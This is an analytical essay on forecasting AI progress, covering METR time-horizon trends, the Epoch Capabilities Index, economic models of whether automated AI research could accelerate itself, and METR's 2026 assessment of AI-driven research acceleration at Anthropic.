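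The best models passed through that easy stretch in 2024 and early 2025. The horizon doubled about every 80 days from GPT-4o to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and about every 113 days from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4.5. Some of the acceleration since 2024 could therefore be an artefact of the scale, though two intervals between noisy measurements aren't enough to show how much. *METR time horizons now 10x year* suggests another temporary cause. Companies were rapidly increasing their spending on reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from the results of its own attempts, and that spending can't keep growing so fast once it makes up a large share of the total.

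### The case for a plateau

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted an S-curve to the 15 leading models in METR's data up to November 2025. They found that the curve's inflection point, where absolute growth is fastest, was on 6 June 2025. The S-curve's average squared error was 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential.

That comparison favours the S-curve because it measures errors in minutes, whereas METR fitted its line to logarithms. An estimate of 10 minutes for a model with a horizon of 5 minutes is wrong by a factor of two but adds only 25 to the squared error. An estimate of 204 minutes for a model with a horizon of 170 minutes is wrong by only 20 per cent but adds 1,156. The fit in minutes therefore depends largely on the last few models, while the fit in logarithms weights early and late models equally.

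An S-curve reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point. The best models in June 2025 had horizons of around 100 minutes on the old tasks, so an inflection point then would put the ceiling at a little over three hours. Opus 4.5, released five days after the newest model in the data, reached 4.8 hours on the same tasks.

Ge and colleagues also proposed a model with two parts. One S-curve represents a base model's ability and another represents reasoning, the step-by-step working that OpenAI's o1 introduced in September 2024. The overall horizon is

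horizon = constant × base × (1 + constant × reasoning)

They prove that multiplying several S-curves with evenly spaced inflection points produces roughly exponential growth, though at a declining rate, until the last curve flattens. As with Kurzweil's cascade, the overall curve keeps rising only if a new technology arrives in time. In their fit, the base curve's inflection point fell in November 2024 and the reasoning curve's in June 2026.

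This version's forecasts almost matched METR's exponential until July 2026, then plateaued. METR's November update, in which some capabilities were still growing exponentially, is evidence against a plateau that early. A third S-curve could explain the continued growth, but the model cannot predict when one will begin. Ge and colleagues wanted to show that data up to 2025 fitted a plateau about as well as continued growth, and they regarded both as plausible. They did not present the model as a rigorous forecast.

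### What slower growth in computing power would do

All three readings extend a curve without accounting for the resources behind it. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025), Parker Whitfill, Ben Snodin and Joel Becker start from the fact that the computing power used for AI also grew exponentially from 2019 to 2025. In their model, companies need computing power both to train models and to discover better algorithms. If the horizon and computing power both grew at constant rates, the model implies that the two rates are proportional.

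Halving the growth rate of computing power would then double the horizon's doubling time, from seven months to 14. The horizon must double five times to grow from Opus 4.5's 5.3 hours to a working month of about 170 hours. That would take just under three years at the old rate and almost six at the new one. Using OpenAI's projections of its computing power, Whitfill and his colleagues found that an 80 per cent horizon of one month would arrive seven years later than if the simple trend continued.

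The forecast assumes no self-sustaining acceleration. If AI systems could find better algorithms without more chips, slower growth in computing power would matter less. The past trend was steady while the inputs were growing, so it can't show how much of the growth would continue if they stopped growing. The same is true of the chip industry, where research effort also grew.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

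The research group Epoch AI measures progress on a different scale. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines many benchmarks into a single number. The method resembles the one behind time horizons, but it does not use human working time. Each model has a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D, and the odds that the model gets a question right are

odds of success = e^(a(C − D))

where a measures how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. Epoch estimates all these numbers together from the models' scores. Models that never took the same test can still be compared through others that took both.

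The formula fixes only differences in capability, so Epoch has to choose where the scale starts and how large a point is. It does this by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. A score of 150 therefore doesn't mean 15 per cent more capability than 130, just as 30 °C is not twice as hot as 15 °C.

On this scale, the best models have improved in roughly a straight line, by about 14 points a year since September 2024. Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November 2026. Fourteen points a year from GPT-5's 150 would have given about 168 by then, so growth has lately been somewhat faster than the line. (Whether AI's own contribution to research caused this is a separate question.)

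A straight line on Epoch's index and an exponential in METR's horizon can describe the same progress. Taking logarithms of METR's formula gives

log odds = β(log h − log t)

and Epoch's formula gives

log odds = a(C − D)

The two have the same form, with log h in place of C and log t in place of D. If the index rises by a fixed number of points each year, the logarithm of the horizon should also rise by a fixed amount each year, which means the horizon grows exponentially.

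Some forecasters use this relationship to estimate horizons too long for METR to measure, but the results are very uncertain. If 14 points correspond to a year of growth at METR's rate since 2023, one doubling equals about 5 points. At the rate since 2024, it equals about 3.4 points. Fable 5.2 scores 24 points above GPT-5, so its horizon would be about 100 hours using the 2023 rate and nearly 500 hours using the 2024 rate. Naam found that such conversions gave 80 per cent horizons 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's.

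### Chess ratings and the choice of scale

Progress in Felten's chess example is ambiguous in the same way, since the programs improved linearly in Elo points but exponentially in their odds of winning. In the Bradley-Terry model behind the ratings, each player has a strength, and one player's odds of beating another are the ratio of their strengths. A player three times as strong as an opponent wins three games for each one lost. A player ten times as strong is rated 400 Elo points higher.

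Suppose a program gains 50 points a year and regularly plays an opponent whose strength never changes. Its record, excluding draws, would be as follows.

| Year | Rating compared with opponent | Odds of winning | Games won |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −400 | 0.1 | 9% |
| 4 | −200 | 0.32 | 24% |
| 8 | 0 | 1 | 50% |
| 12 | +200 | 3.2 | 76% |
| 16 | +400 | 10 | 91% |

The program's rating rises in a straight line, its odds of winning grow exponentially, and its share of wins follows an S-curve. Someone who saw only the share of wins might conclude after year 12 that the program had begun to stall, although its rating was still rising at the same rate.

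METR's horizon corresponds closely to the odds in the table. With GPT-5's β of about 0.8, doubling the horizon multiplies the odds of success on a given task by about 1.8. Gaining 100 Elo points multiplies a chess program's odds of winning a game by about the same factor, so a horizon that doubles every seven months is like a chess program that gains 100 points every seven months.

### What an infinite time horizon would mean

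Small gains in reliability can produce large gains in the horizon. If a single mistake ruins a task with many steps, an AI that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time has an even chance of completing 69 steps. At 99.5 per cent, that rises to 138 steps. Halving the error rate doubles the length, so task length can grow exponentially if the error rate falls by a steady percentage.

Ord compares the time horizon to the mean time between failures, an engineering measure. Suppose a machine fails on 10 per cent of its tasks and the failure rate falls by one percentage point a year. At first it completes an average of ten tasks per failure. After five years it completes 20, after nine years 100, and after ten years the number is infinite. The formula has a finite-time singularity at year ten, which means only that the machine has stopped failing.

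Physicists call this a coordinate singularity, an infinity that disappears when one measures the same thing differently. Early descriptions of black holes had one at the event horizon, and physicists took decades to establish that nothing becomes infinite there. Ord argues that an infinite METR horizon would likewise mean only that an AI performs the benchmark's kinds of task with perfect reliability, however long they are. The AI could still lack creativity or the ability to keep learning from a few examples, and another system could still solve harder problems with less computing power.

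An infinite horizon would also do little by itself to speed up research. The horizon measures how long a task the AI can complete, not how fast it completes the task, so Ord doubts that a rising horizon would shorten the generation time.

### What "exponential" can mean for AI

An hour of human work is a real unit, unlike an index point. If the horizon doubled in seven months, models can now complete tasks that take people twice as long as before. Anyone can test a forecast based on task length, such as the date when a model will complete half of a set of week-long software tasks. That date doesn't depend on whether the chart's vertical axis shows hours, logarithms or index points.

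But the doubling does not show that AI became twice as capable. Progress would still be exponential if we measured it by the square root of the horizon, but it would double every 14 months instead of every seven. It would be linear if we used the logarithm. Whether growth is faster than exponential also depends on the scale. A quantity that doubles once in the first year, twice in the second and three times in the third grows faster than exponentially, but its logarithm grows only quadratically.

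The growth exponent also changes with the choice of measure. If A follows dA/dt = kA^p and someone measures A^m instead, the new exponent is 1 + (p − 1)/m. Squaring the measure turns an exponent of 2 into 1.5, and taking its square root turns it into 3. A p above 1 remains above 1 for any positive m, but its size is meaningful only for a given scale. A finite-time singularity depends less on the scale. Ord shows that it appears at the same date on any two scales if each grows without limit whenever the other does, as a quantity and its logarithm do. This result does not cover the share of tasks solved, which cannot exceed 100 per cent.

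Neither measure can show by itself whether AI progress compounds like savings, because nobody knows how much faster a model with twice the horizon, or 14 more index points, would improve its successor. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) makes a similar point about economic models of AI research, in which the level of technology "has no natural units". The paper therefore compares growth rates, which gives a return to research like the one estimated for chips.

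## Whether AI research can sustain its own acceleration

Economists use Charles Jones's equation for research to work out what would happen if AI systems did the research while the supply of people and chips stayed fixed. They replace the researchers in the equation with AI systems and estimate the exponents from past progress in software.

### When copies of an AI do the research

In Jones's equation,

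dA/dt = cL^a A^(1−b)

A is now algorithmic efficiency and L is research effort. The exponent a measures how much additional researchers speed up progress, and b how quickly improvements get harder to find. If AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips, their number depends on how much computing power each one needs. Software that needs half as much lets a company run twice as many copies. Research effort is therefore the available computing power, C, multiplied by efficiency:

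L = CA

Substituting this into Jones's equation, as Ord does, gives

dA/dt = cC^a A^(1 + a − b)

With C fixed, the growth exponent p is 1 + a − b, the same as for chips that design chips. Growth accelerates if a is larger than b, or equivalently if the return to research, r = a/b, is above 1. Each doubling of cumulative research effort then more than doubles efficiency, and therefore the AI workforce available for the next round.

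The table shows how much depends on r. It assumes that a = 1 and that efficiency first doubles in six months.

| Return to research r | Length of the tenth doubling | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 29 months | 12.3 years |
| 1 | 6 months | 5 years |
| 1.2 | 2 months | 3.1 years |
| 1.5 | 3 weeks | 2.2 years |
| 3.5 | 2 days | 1.3 years |

Raising r from 0.8 to 1.2 cuts the time for a thousandfold gain from twelve years to three, so a forecaster needs to know r quite precisely. (The bottom row is unrealistic, because training a new model takes far longer than two days.)

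Ord points out that A measures an AI's efficiency, not its intelligence, so the equation describes a growing workforce of equally intelligent researchers. Since an AI could also work on making itself more intelligent, Ord regards the model as something of a lower bound.

### Returns estimated from chess programs and other software

The best data come from Stockfish, an open-source chess program. In *Estimating Idea Production*, Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) converted Stockfish's rating gains between 2013 and 2024 into equivalent savings in computing power. They measured research effort by the number of tests completed each day on the project's testing platform. They estimated r at 0.825, with a standard error of 0.15. That is a little more than one standard error below 1, so the data favour a slowdown but don't rule out acceleration.

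A common shortcut would have given a very different answer. Stockfish's efficiency grew by 55 per cent a year and the number of tests by 23 per cent, and dividing one by the other gives 2.4, almost three times the fitted value. The division is valid only once effort and progress have both settled into steady exponential growth. (It was also the source of the return of 5 for chips.)

For each of the other kinds of software, Erdil and colleagues had only one long-run figure for efficiency growth, and they measured research effort by counting the people who had published papers.

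| Software | Doubling time of efficiency | Median r | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 9 months | 1.44 | 0.82 to 2.42 |
| Reinforcement learning | 11 months | 1.58 | 0.46 to 3.67 |
| SAT solvers (for logic problems) | 2 years | 3.54 | 1.28 to 6.90 |
| Linear programming | 6.3 years | 1.08 | 0.25 to 3.10 |

All four medians are above 1, but only the interval for SAT solvers excludes values below 1. The intervals also assume that Jones's equation is right and that counting authors is a fair measure of effort. Erdil and colleagues checked that assumption on Bloom's data for the American economy. Research effort and productivity had risen so closely together that 67 years of data gave about as much information on a and b separately as three independent observations would. The researchers couldn't even rule out that measured research effort had no effect, though they did find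 an effect for Stockfish.

Eth and Davidson concluded in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that the feedback from automated research could overcome diminishing returns. Tadepalli lists their range for r as 1 to 4, and lists Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill's central estimate for language models as 1.89, with a range of 1.07 to 3.21. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) gives a central value of 1.2 and a range of 0.4 to 3.6. Davidson and Houlden note that their paper and Eth and Davidson's both draw heavily on 2024 estimates by Besiroglu and colleagues, so the agreement between the two papers is weaker evidence than it looks.

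### The loop as a product of three elasticities

The condition r > 1 assumes that AI already does all the research. Cunningham, Wu and colleagues wanted a condition that also applies while people do much of it. They follow a small improvement once around the loop: more efficient algorithms make a more capable model, the model adds to research effort, and the effort makes algorithms more efficient. Each link has an elasticity (the percentage response to a 1 per cent change), and acceleration sustains itself if

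return to research × response of effort to capability × response of capability to efficiency > 1

They set the return to research at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and the inputs to research have both roughly tripled each year. They set the response of capability to efficiency at 6.5, measured on the Epoch Capabilities Index, so a 1 per cent gain in efficiency adds 0.065 index points and a doubling adds 4.5. They derived the 6.5 by comparing models' scores with the computing power used to train them, assuming that better algorithms have the same effect as more chips.

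Nobody has measured the remaining link, how much research effort rises with capability, so Cunningham, Wu and colleagues calculate how strong it would have to be. To keep the growth rate constant, each additional index point must raise research effort by about 15 per cent (1/6.5 ≈ 0.15). With continuous compounding, the 4.5 points from one doubling of efficiency then double research effort, which is just enough. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so to meet this requirement, switching to it would have had to make Anthropic's research about 15 per cent more productive.

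The available evidence suggests a weaker response. Anthropic's engineers reported that AI had made them four times as productive, and its models gained 16 index points over the same period. The natural logarithm of 4 is 1.39, so reported productivity rose by 1.39/16 = 0.087, or about 9 per cent, per point. The product of the three elasticities is then 1 × 0.087 × 6.5, or 0.56.

Cunningham, Wu and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. It also describes only the engineers' own tasks, and a company whose engineers work four times as fast doesn't get four times as much research if its experiments take as long as before. But growth may have sped up recently, which an average over 16 points wouldn't show. If productivity doubled over the first 12 points and doubled again over the last four, the average would still be 9 per cent per point, but the rate over the last four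 would be 17 per cent per point, which is above the threshold.

### What a loop below the threshold still does

A loop that can't sustain itself can still make progress much faster. Suppose hiring and new chips alone would raise efficiency by 1 per cent. If the loop product is x, that 1 per cent leads to a further x per cent, which leads to x² per cent, and so on. The total is

1 + x + x² + x³ + … = 1/(1 − x)

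For x = 0.56, this is about 2.3. If hiring and chip purchases alone would double efficiency every 12 months, the loop would cut the doubling time to a little over five months. Growth would be exponential at the higher rate and would slow if the company stopped expanding. But the growth rate would more than double while x rose from zero to 0.56, and an observer could easily mistake this for the start of an explosion.

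The multiplier rises steeply near the threshold, to 4 at x = 0.75 and 10 at x = 0.9. It also depends on the annual growth of algorithmic efficiency, for which Cunningham, Wu and colleagues collected widely differing estimates. The table keeps their other values fixed.

| Growth in efficiency per year | Return to research | Loop product x | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold (small models) | 0.37 | 0.21 | 1.3 |
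| 2.5-fold (large models) | 0.83 | 0.47 | 1.9 |
| 3-fold (their choice) | 1 | 0.56 | 2.3 |
| 10-fold (all stages of development) | 2.1 | 1.18 | none: growth accelerates |

The tenfold estimate, which Anson Ho published in 2026, would therefore reverse the conclusion without any change in how useful AI is to researchers.

### Capability and efficiency as separate limits

In Jones's equation, enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. Tadepalli finds this implausible for AI research, because it implies that some number of first-year computer science students could outperform Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli's own model divides research into many tasks, all of them necessary. Capability is the share of tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency is how much AI achieves on those tasks per unit of computing power.

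If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people slow the rest, which economists call the Baumol effect. With Tadepalli's baseline values, an AI that can do half the tasks raises research output at most about sixfold, however many copies the company runs. At nine-tenths of the tasks, the limit is about 370-fold. If only capability improves, the company has to spread the same computing power over more tasks and gains no AI workers. Self-sustaining acceleration therefore needs a return above 1 on both efficiency and capability.

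Tadepalli estimates that efficiency grew about 2.5-fold a year, while research staff grew about 2.4-fold. The ratio of the logarithms of these two growth factors is 1.07.

Estimating the return on capability takes more steps. METR's time horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023, and Tadepalli attributes 46 per cent of that growth to better software and the rest to more computing power. Tadepalli infers from the lengths of METR's tasks that each doubling of the horizon lets AI take over about 60 per cent of the work that only people could do before. Combining these estimates with an assumption about how far tasks can substitute for one another gives a return of 3.45.

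Both figures are very uncertain. The 95 per cent interval is 0.45 to 2.52 for efficiency and 0.60 to 8.22 for capability. Tadepalli drew 200,000 combinations of plausible inputs, and in 49 per cent of them both returns exceeded 1. In another 37 per cent, only the efficiency return fell short. The 49 per cent depends on ranges that Tadepalli chose to cover the published estimates, so it is not a probability of acceleration.

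The capability figure is less certain than its distance from 1 suggests. The 60 per cent comes from only 15 tasks, each of which took people more than four hours. Including all tasks above one hour lowers that percentage to 30 and the return to about 1.4. The method also assumes that an AI can do every task up to a certain length and none beyond it, but models' success varies widely among tasks of similar length.

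The result depends most on the rate of efficiency growth. Estimates in Tadepalli's sources range from 9 per cent to more than threefold a year. None of the draws in the slowest fifth for efficiency growth led to acceleration, compared with 85 per cent of those in the fastest fifth. Knowing the true rate would remove 45 per cent of the uncertainty, more than knowing all the other inputs together.

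Both 2026 calculations put the central return to research close to 1, but they differ over how strongly research effort responds to better AI. Cunningham, Wu and colleagues estimate the response over the past two years, when people still did much of the work, and find it too weak for AI research to sustain its own acceleration. Tadepalli's condition describes what happens eventually if capability and efficiency keep improving at their recent rates relative to research effort. Once AI does nearly all the tasks, a 1 per cent gain in efficiency can add almost 1 per cent to research effort. The loop can therefore become strong enough later even if it is too weak today, but neither calculation gives a date for the change.

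Both also calculate their returns by dividing growth rates, the shortcut that overstated Stockfish's return almost threefold. An error that large here would put the return on efficiency well below 1.

### Chips for experiments

Better software can multiply the number of AI researchers, but those researchers also need chips to test their ideas. Whitfill and Wu (2025) show in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* that whether AI research can sustain its own acceleration depends on how easily thinking can replace experiments, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution.

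If the elasticity of substitution between researchers and experiments is above 1, careful planning can make up for missing experiments, and the condition for acceleration is still r > 1. If it is below 1, the shortage of experiments eventually limits research, however many AI researchers there are. Growth could then accelerate only if ideas became easier to find, in which case a constant number of human researchers would be enough. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible.

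If the elasticity is exactly 1, r has to exceed 1 divided by the share of research that thinking contributes. Ho and Whitfill put computing at about two-thirds of research spending. If that share reflects computing's contribution, thinking accounts for one-third and r would have to exceed 3, which is more than most of the estimates for software.

Whitfill and Wu estimated the elasticity from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. When computing gets cheaper relative to salaries, a company that can easily substitute one for the other should buy much more computing per employee. Counting all research computing, they estimated an elasticity of 2.58. But larger models need larger experiments, so they also counted how many experiments close to the size of the leading models each company could afford. This gave an estimate of −0.10. A negative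 elasticity is impossible in theory, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that thinking can't replace experiments at all. The results differ because computing became much cheaper relative to salaries while a full-size experiment became more expensive.

The data are too weak to show which of the two estimates is better. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research computing, so they assumed that every company used a third as much for research as for training, in every year. That assumption kept the number of full-size experiments constant, and they warn that it could make the second estimate badly wrong. The ratio is also doubtful. According to an Epoch AI estimate that Cunningham, Wu and colleagues cite, experiments took up about 90 per cent of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024, and final training runs only 10 per cent.

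Eth and Davidson reply to the objection by arguing that better algorithms have also reduced the computing power that experiments and training runs need, so a fixed stock of chips could run more and more experiments. Their argument works if experiments can stay the same size. Whitfill and Wu point out that the same algorithms also make the leading models more powerful, so an experiment at the leading edge still takes the same fraction of the company's chips. The reply then depends on whether researchers can use small experiments to predict what will work in large models. If they can learn as much from a model a thousandth of the size, they can run a thousand times as many experiments.

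A large workforce also needs enough separate tasks to work on. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* argues that standard models wrongly treat research as divisible without limit, so that each doubling of the number of researchers speeds up progress by the same proportion. With millions of AI copies, many would repeat one another's work or wait for results. In Jones's equation, a would fall as the workforce grew, and r would fall with it. The article still predicts that automated research will eventually produce an explosion.

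### Efficiency gains that need larger models

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, found that much of the past growth in efficiency depended on growth in computing power. They started from an estimate that language models became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023, and tried to reproduce that gain by training small models with and without the main inventions of the period. Together, all the changes they tested made the small models 7.9 times as efficient. This is less than the 21.7 times they would get by multiplying the separate gains, because some of the changes overlap.

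Most of the missing gain came from the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. Its advantage over the older LSTM design grew with scale, from about 8-fold at the lower of the two performance levels the study compared to 29-fold at the higher. Extrapolating to the computing power typical of notable models in 2023, the study estimated an advantage of about 350-fold for an early form of the transformer. A better balance between model size and the amount of training data added a further 3.7-fold gain. On a logarithmic scale, these two changes account for 88 per cent of the 3,360-fold total gain that the study could explain.

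Part of what looked like a stream of new algorithms was therefore the growing advantage of one invention as training runs got larger. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with a series of ever larger transformers that share the same design. Their efficiency advantage grows by 63 per cent a year when measured against an LSTM, but doesn't grow at all when measured against a plain transformer. This kind of progress would stop if a company stopped adding chips, so an estimate of the return to research that includes it is too high for a model that assumes fixed computing power.

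The transformers in these experiments had at most 29 million parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network, so the figures for 2023 depend on a very long extrapolation. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), the source of the 22,000-fold estimate, had also found that improvements that grow with scale had a negligible effect. That study fitted curves to published results for many different models, whereas Gundlach and colleagues ran controlled comparisons, which are better at isolating the effect of one change.

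Cunningham, Wu and colleagues accept that past progress favoured large models but suggest why this might change. Companies expected to have more chips each year, so they looked for algorithms that would work well on more chips. Researchers with a fixed supply would have reason to look for methods that suit small training runs, as university laboratories already do. Nobody has tested how much progress such a search would bring. The search would at least need fewer large experiments, whereas inventions that help only at large scale are easy to miss in small experiments.

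### Data and the harder parts of research

Better models also need suitable data. The AI researcher Beren Millidge has argued that most progress credited to algorithms came from better data. A company can gain only once from filtering poor text out of a training set. Data for later stages of training, such as automatically marked exercises, may be easier to expand, and AI could help write the exercises. Gundlach and colleagues left data out of their experiments, but they cite a comparison in which most older web datasets differed in efficiency by no more than a factor of three. Cunningham, Wu and colleagues list data as a possible bottleneck but have almost no figures on what companies spend on it.

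AI may also speed up only some parts of its own development. Amdahl's law then applies to costs. If AI can improve only a step that accounts for half the cost of training a model, the total can never fall by more than half. Other improvements have a limit too. Code that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at best double in speed. Cunningham, Wu and colleagues therefore expect growth spurts, in which progress accelerates until the parts that AI can't improve make up most of the cost. In METR's tests on the NanoGPT contest, agents found easy improvements and then stalled, which is consistent with this prediction.

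However, the loop needs only the narrow abilities that improve algorithms, which are among the easiest to check automatically. Algorithmic efficiency could therefore accelerate while broader abilities, such as choosing a research direction or running a business, keep improving at their current pace. This would limit the effect on the economy but not necessarily on AI research. Cunningham, Wu and colleagues consider a narrow acceleration more likely in the near term than a broad one. They add that a system built to optimise benchmarks might discover a way of learning that helps with every kind of task, making the acceleration broad.

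### Paying for more chips

All these calculations hold the number of chips fixed, but better models bring in money that buys more chips. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) combines this economic loop with feedback between fields of research. Growth becomes explosive if the loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns. In a simple simulation based on recent AI trends, fully automating software research and automating 5 per cent of the work in other sectors produces a singularity within six years. The bottlenecks the paper considers do not change this result if automation spreads fast enough.

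Revenue spent on computing power can make up for a software loop that is too weak alone. Cunningham, Wu and colleagues derive a condition for this case in which the strengths of the channels add up, so if the software loop contributes 0.56, the revenue loop has to contribute the other 0.44. If companies buy computing power for training in proportion to their revenue, and each 1 per cent more of it adds 0.065 index points, as before, revenue would have to rise by about 7 per cent for each index point. Each year, AI companies' revenue has roughly tripled while the index has gained about 14 points. Revenue has therefore grown by about 8 per cent per point, slightly more than enough.

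That calculation is generous because it attributes all the growth in revenue to better models, although some of it came from customers learning to use existing models. Outside investors also pay for most of the spending, so the supply of chips depends partly on what they expect AI to earn. In the wider economy, the loop still looks weak. Cunningham, Wu and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine out of ten reported that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years.

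The economic loop is also slower than the software loop, because chip factories and data centres take years to build. Spending can't keep tripling for long. An industry that spent 1 per cent of the world's income and tripled its spending every year would be spending 81 per cent of it after four years, unless its products made the world economy grow much faster. Local opposition can slow construction well before that. In the first three months of 2026, it led developers to cancel at least 20 data-centre projects in the United States.

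## The measured pace of progress at Anthropic in 2026

Economic models of AI research depend on how much AI already speeds up the work, and until recently only AI companies had detailed records of that. In August 2026 Anthropic invited METR to examine its records. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks, which have a clear goal and a result that is easy to mark, about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

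### What METR saw and what Anthropic removed

The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and studied internal benchmark scores, the computing power used for training, staff numbers and records of AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work.

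Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR saw scores for unreleased models but neither requested nor received access to the models themselves. METR controlled its own methods and conclusions, but Anthropic could remove any non-public information before publication. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks, saying it could help other developers go faster. Readers can therefore examine METR's benchmark analysis, but they have to take much of its overall judgement on trust.

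### How METR estimated the pace

The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR found that Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. According to *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), the new trend is about 29 points a year, which implies that the earlier trend was about 15 points a year. If the slope doubles, the time horizon doubles in half the time.

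The interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Under other assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR said most of these assumptions fit the data about equally well. Including models from all developers lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR suggested that the gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. After considering all the evidence, including the redacted evidence, most of the team settled on a factor of about two, but would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3.

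The result also depends on unreleased models, which METR put on the same timeline as released ones by dating each model by when most employees could use it. Mowshowitz notes that the public models alone could fit a single jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, with the old rate of progress before and after. The unreleased models don't fit that pattern, and adding them raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. But dprkay found that a jump followed by progress at 1.63 times the old rate also matched the scores well. Part of the measured doubling may therefore be a one-time gain from a larger model.

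### How much of the speed-up came from AI

METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 per cent of the acceleration by October 2026. By that estimate, if progress was 1.9 times as fast as before, it would have been about 1.2 times as fast without AI's additional help. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power for training had not caused the acceleration, but thought other non-AI factors had probably played a large role in late 2025.

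Much of the reasoning behind the 80 per cent is redacted. Anthropic's staff did not agree on how much to credit to AI. In one interview that METR could publish, a researcher said that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now tried far more. Of the 11 researchers METR quotes, two mentioned hiring, one of them as the biggest factor, and another favoured an explanation that appears only as "[redacted non-AI factor]".

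Computing power for experiments is another possible cause. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula by the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt in which software progress is proportional to

L^0.55 × C^0.45

where L is research labour and C is the computing power used for research. If AI doubles what researchers can do, the company has a strong incentive to double C as well, so that they can test the additional ideas. The labour then accounts for 55 per cent of the speed-up and the chips for 45. Applied to METR's 80 per cent, this leaves 44 per cent for AI's direct help and 36 for chips.

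Tadepalli inferred this increase in computing power from Anthropic's incentives rather than measuring it. If chips were scarce, the company might have added far fewer, and AI's direct share would be larger. One could also credit AI with the whole 80 per cent, since the extra chips would have been less useful without it, but only the 44 per cent would count towards self-sustaining acceleration. This is because a process that needs more chips to keep up with its researchers is not accelerating on fixed inputs.

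### The August risk report and the threshold

According to Brinsa, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI in its public risk report of August 2026, but put it at less than twofold. In a private version, it gave a central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher, but was more likely to be lower than higher. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

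Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its own rules for handling dangerous capabilities, includes a threshold for the pace of progress. As Cotra (2026) summarises it in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Anthropic meets the threshold when it observes or expects overall progress at twice the fastest rate it had sustained before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of 15 July was low, as the company had concluded, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

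On 10 November Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the filing, in which the company based this claim on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. A day earlier it had said that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called that assessment uncertain. Both statements can be true, because one is about a single model and the other is about the direction of the company's research.

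Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, thinks the observed progress was already enough. However, METR compared the past year with a 19-month average, while the policy refers to the fastest sustained rate. METR also warned that the earlier period may have been unusually slow for Anthropic, which would make the later increase look larger than it was.

### Productivity figures from 0.84 to 12

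Other evidence concerns individual programmers and researchers. The table gives each result as a speed-up, where 1 means no change.

| Evidence | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| METR's randomised trial, early 2025 | 0.84 |
| METR's follow-up data, reported in February 2026 | 1.04 to 1.22 |
| METR's survey, 2026 | 1.4 to 2 |
| Anthropic staff on Opus 4.5 | 2 (median) |
| Anthropic staff on Mythos Preview | 4 |
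| Code merged per engineer at Anthropic, second quarter of 2026 | 8 |
| Anthropic staff on their best internal model, October 2026 | 12 |

In the 2025 trial, 16 experienced developers worked on software they knew well, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each task. The developers took 19 per cent longer with AI, but afterwards believed it had made them about 20 per cent faster. The models tested are long out of date, but the trial still shows that people can misjudge even whether AI speeds them up or slows them down.

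METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) mentions newer data in which developers from the first trial took about 18 per cent less time with AI, and newly recruited ones about 4 per cent less, though both results were also consistent with no effect. By then many developers withheld tasks they refused to do without AI, so the experiment probably missed the work on which AI helped most.

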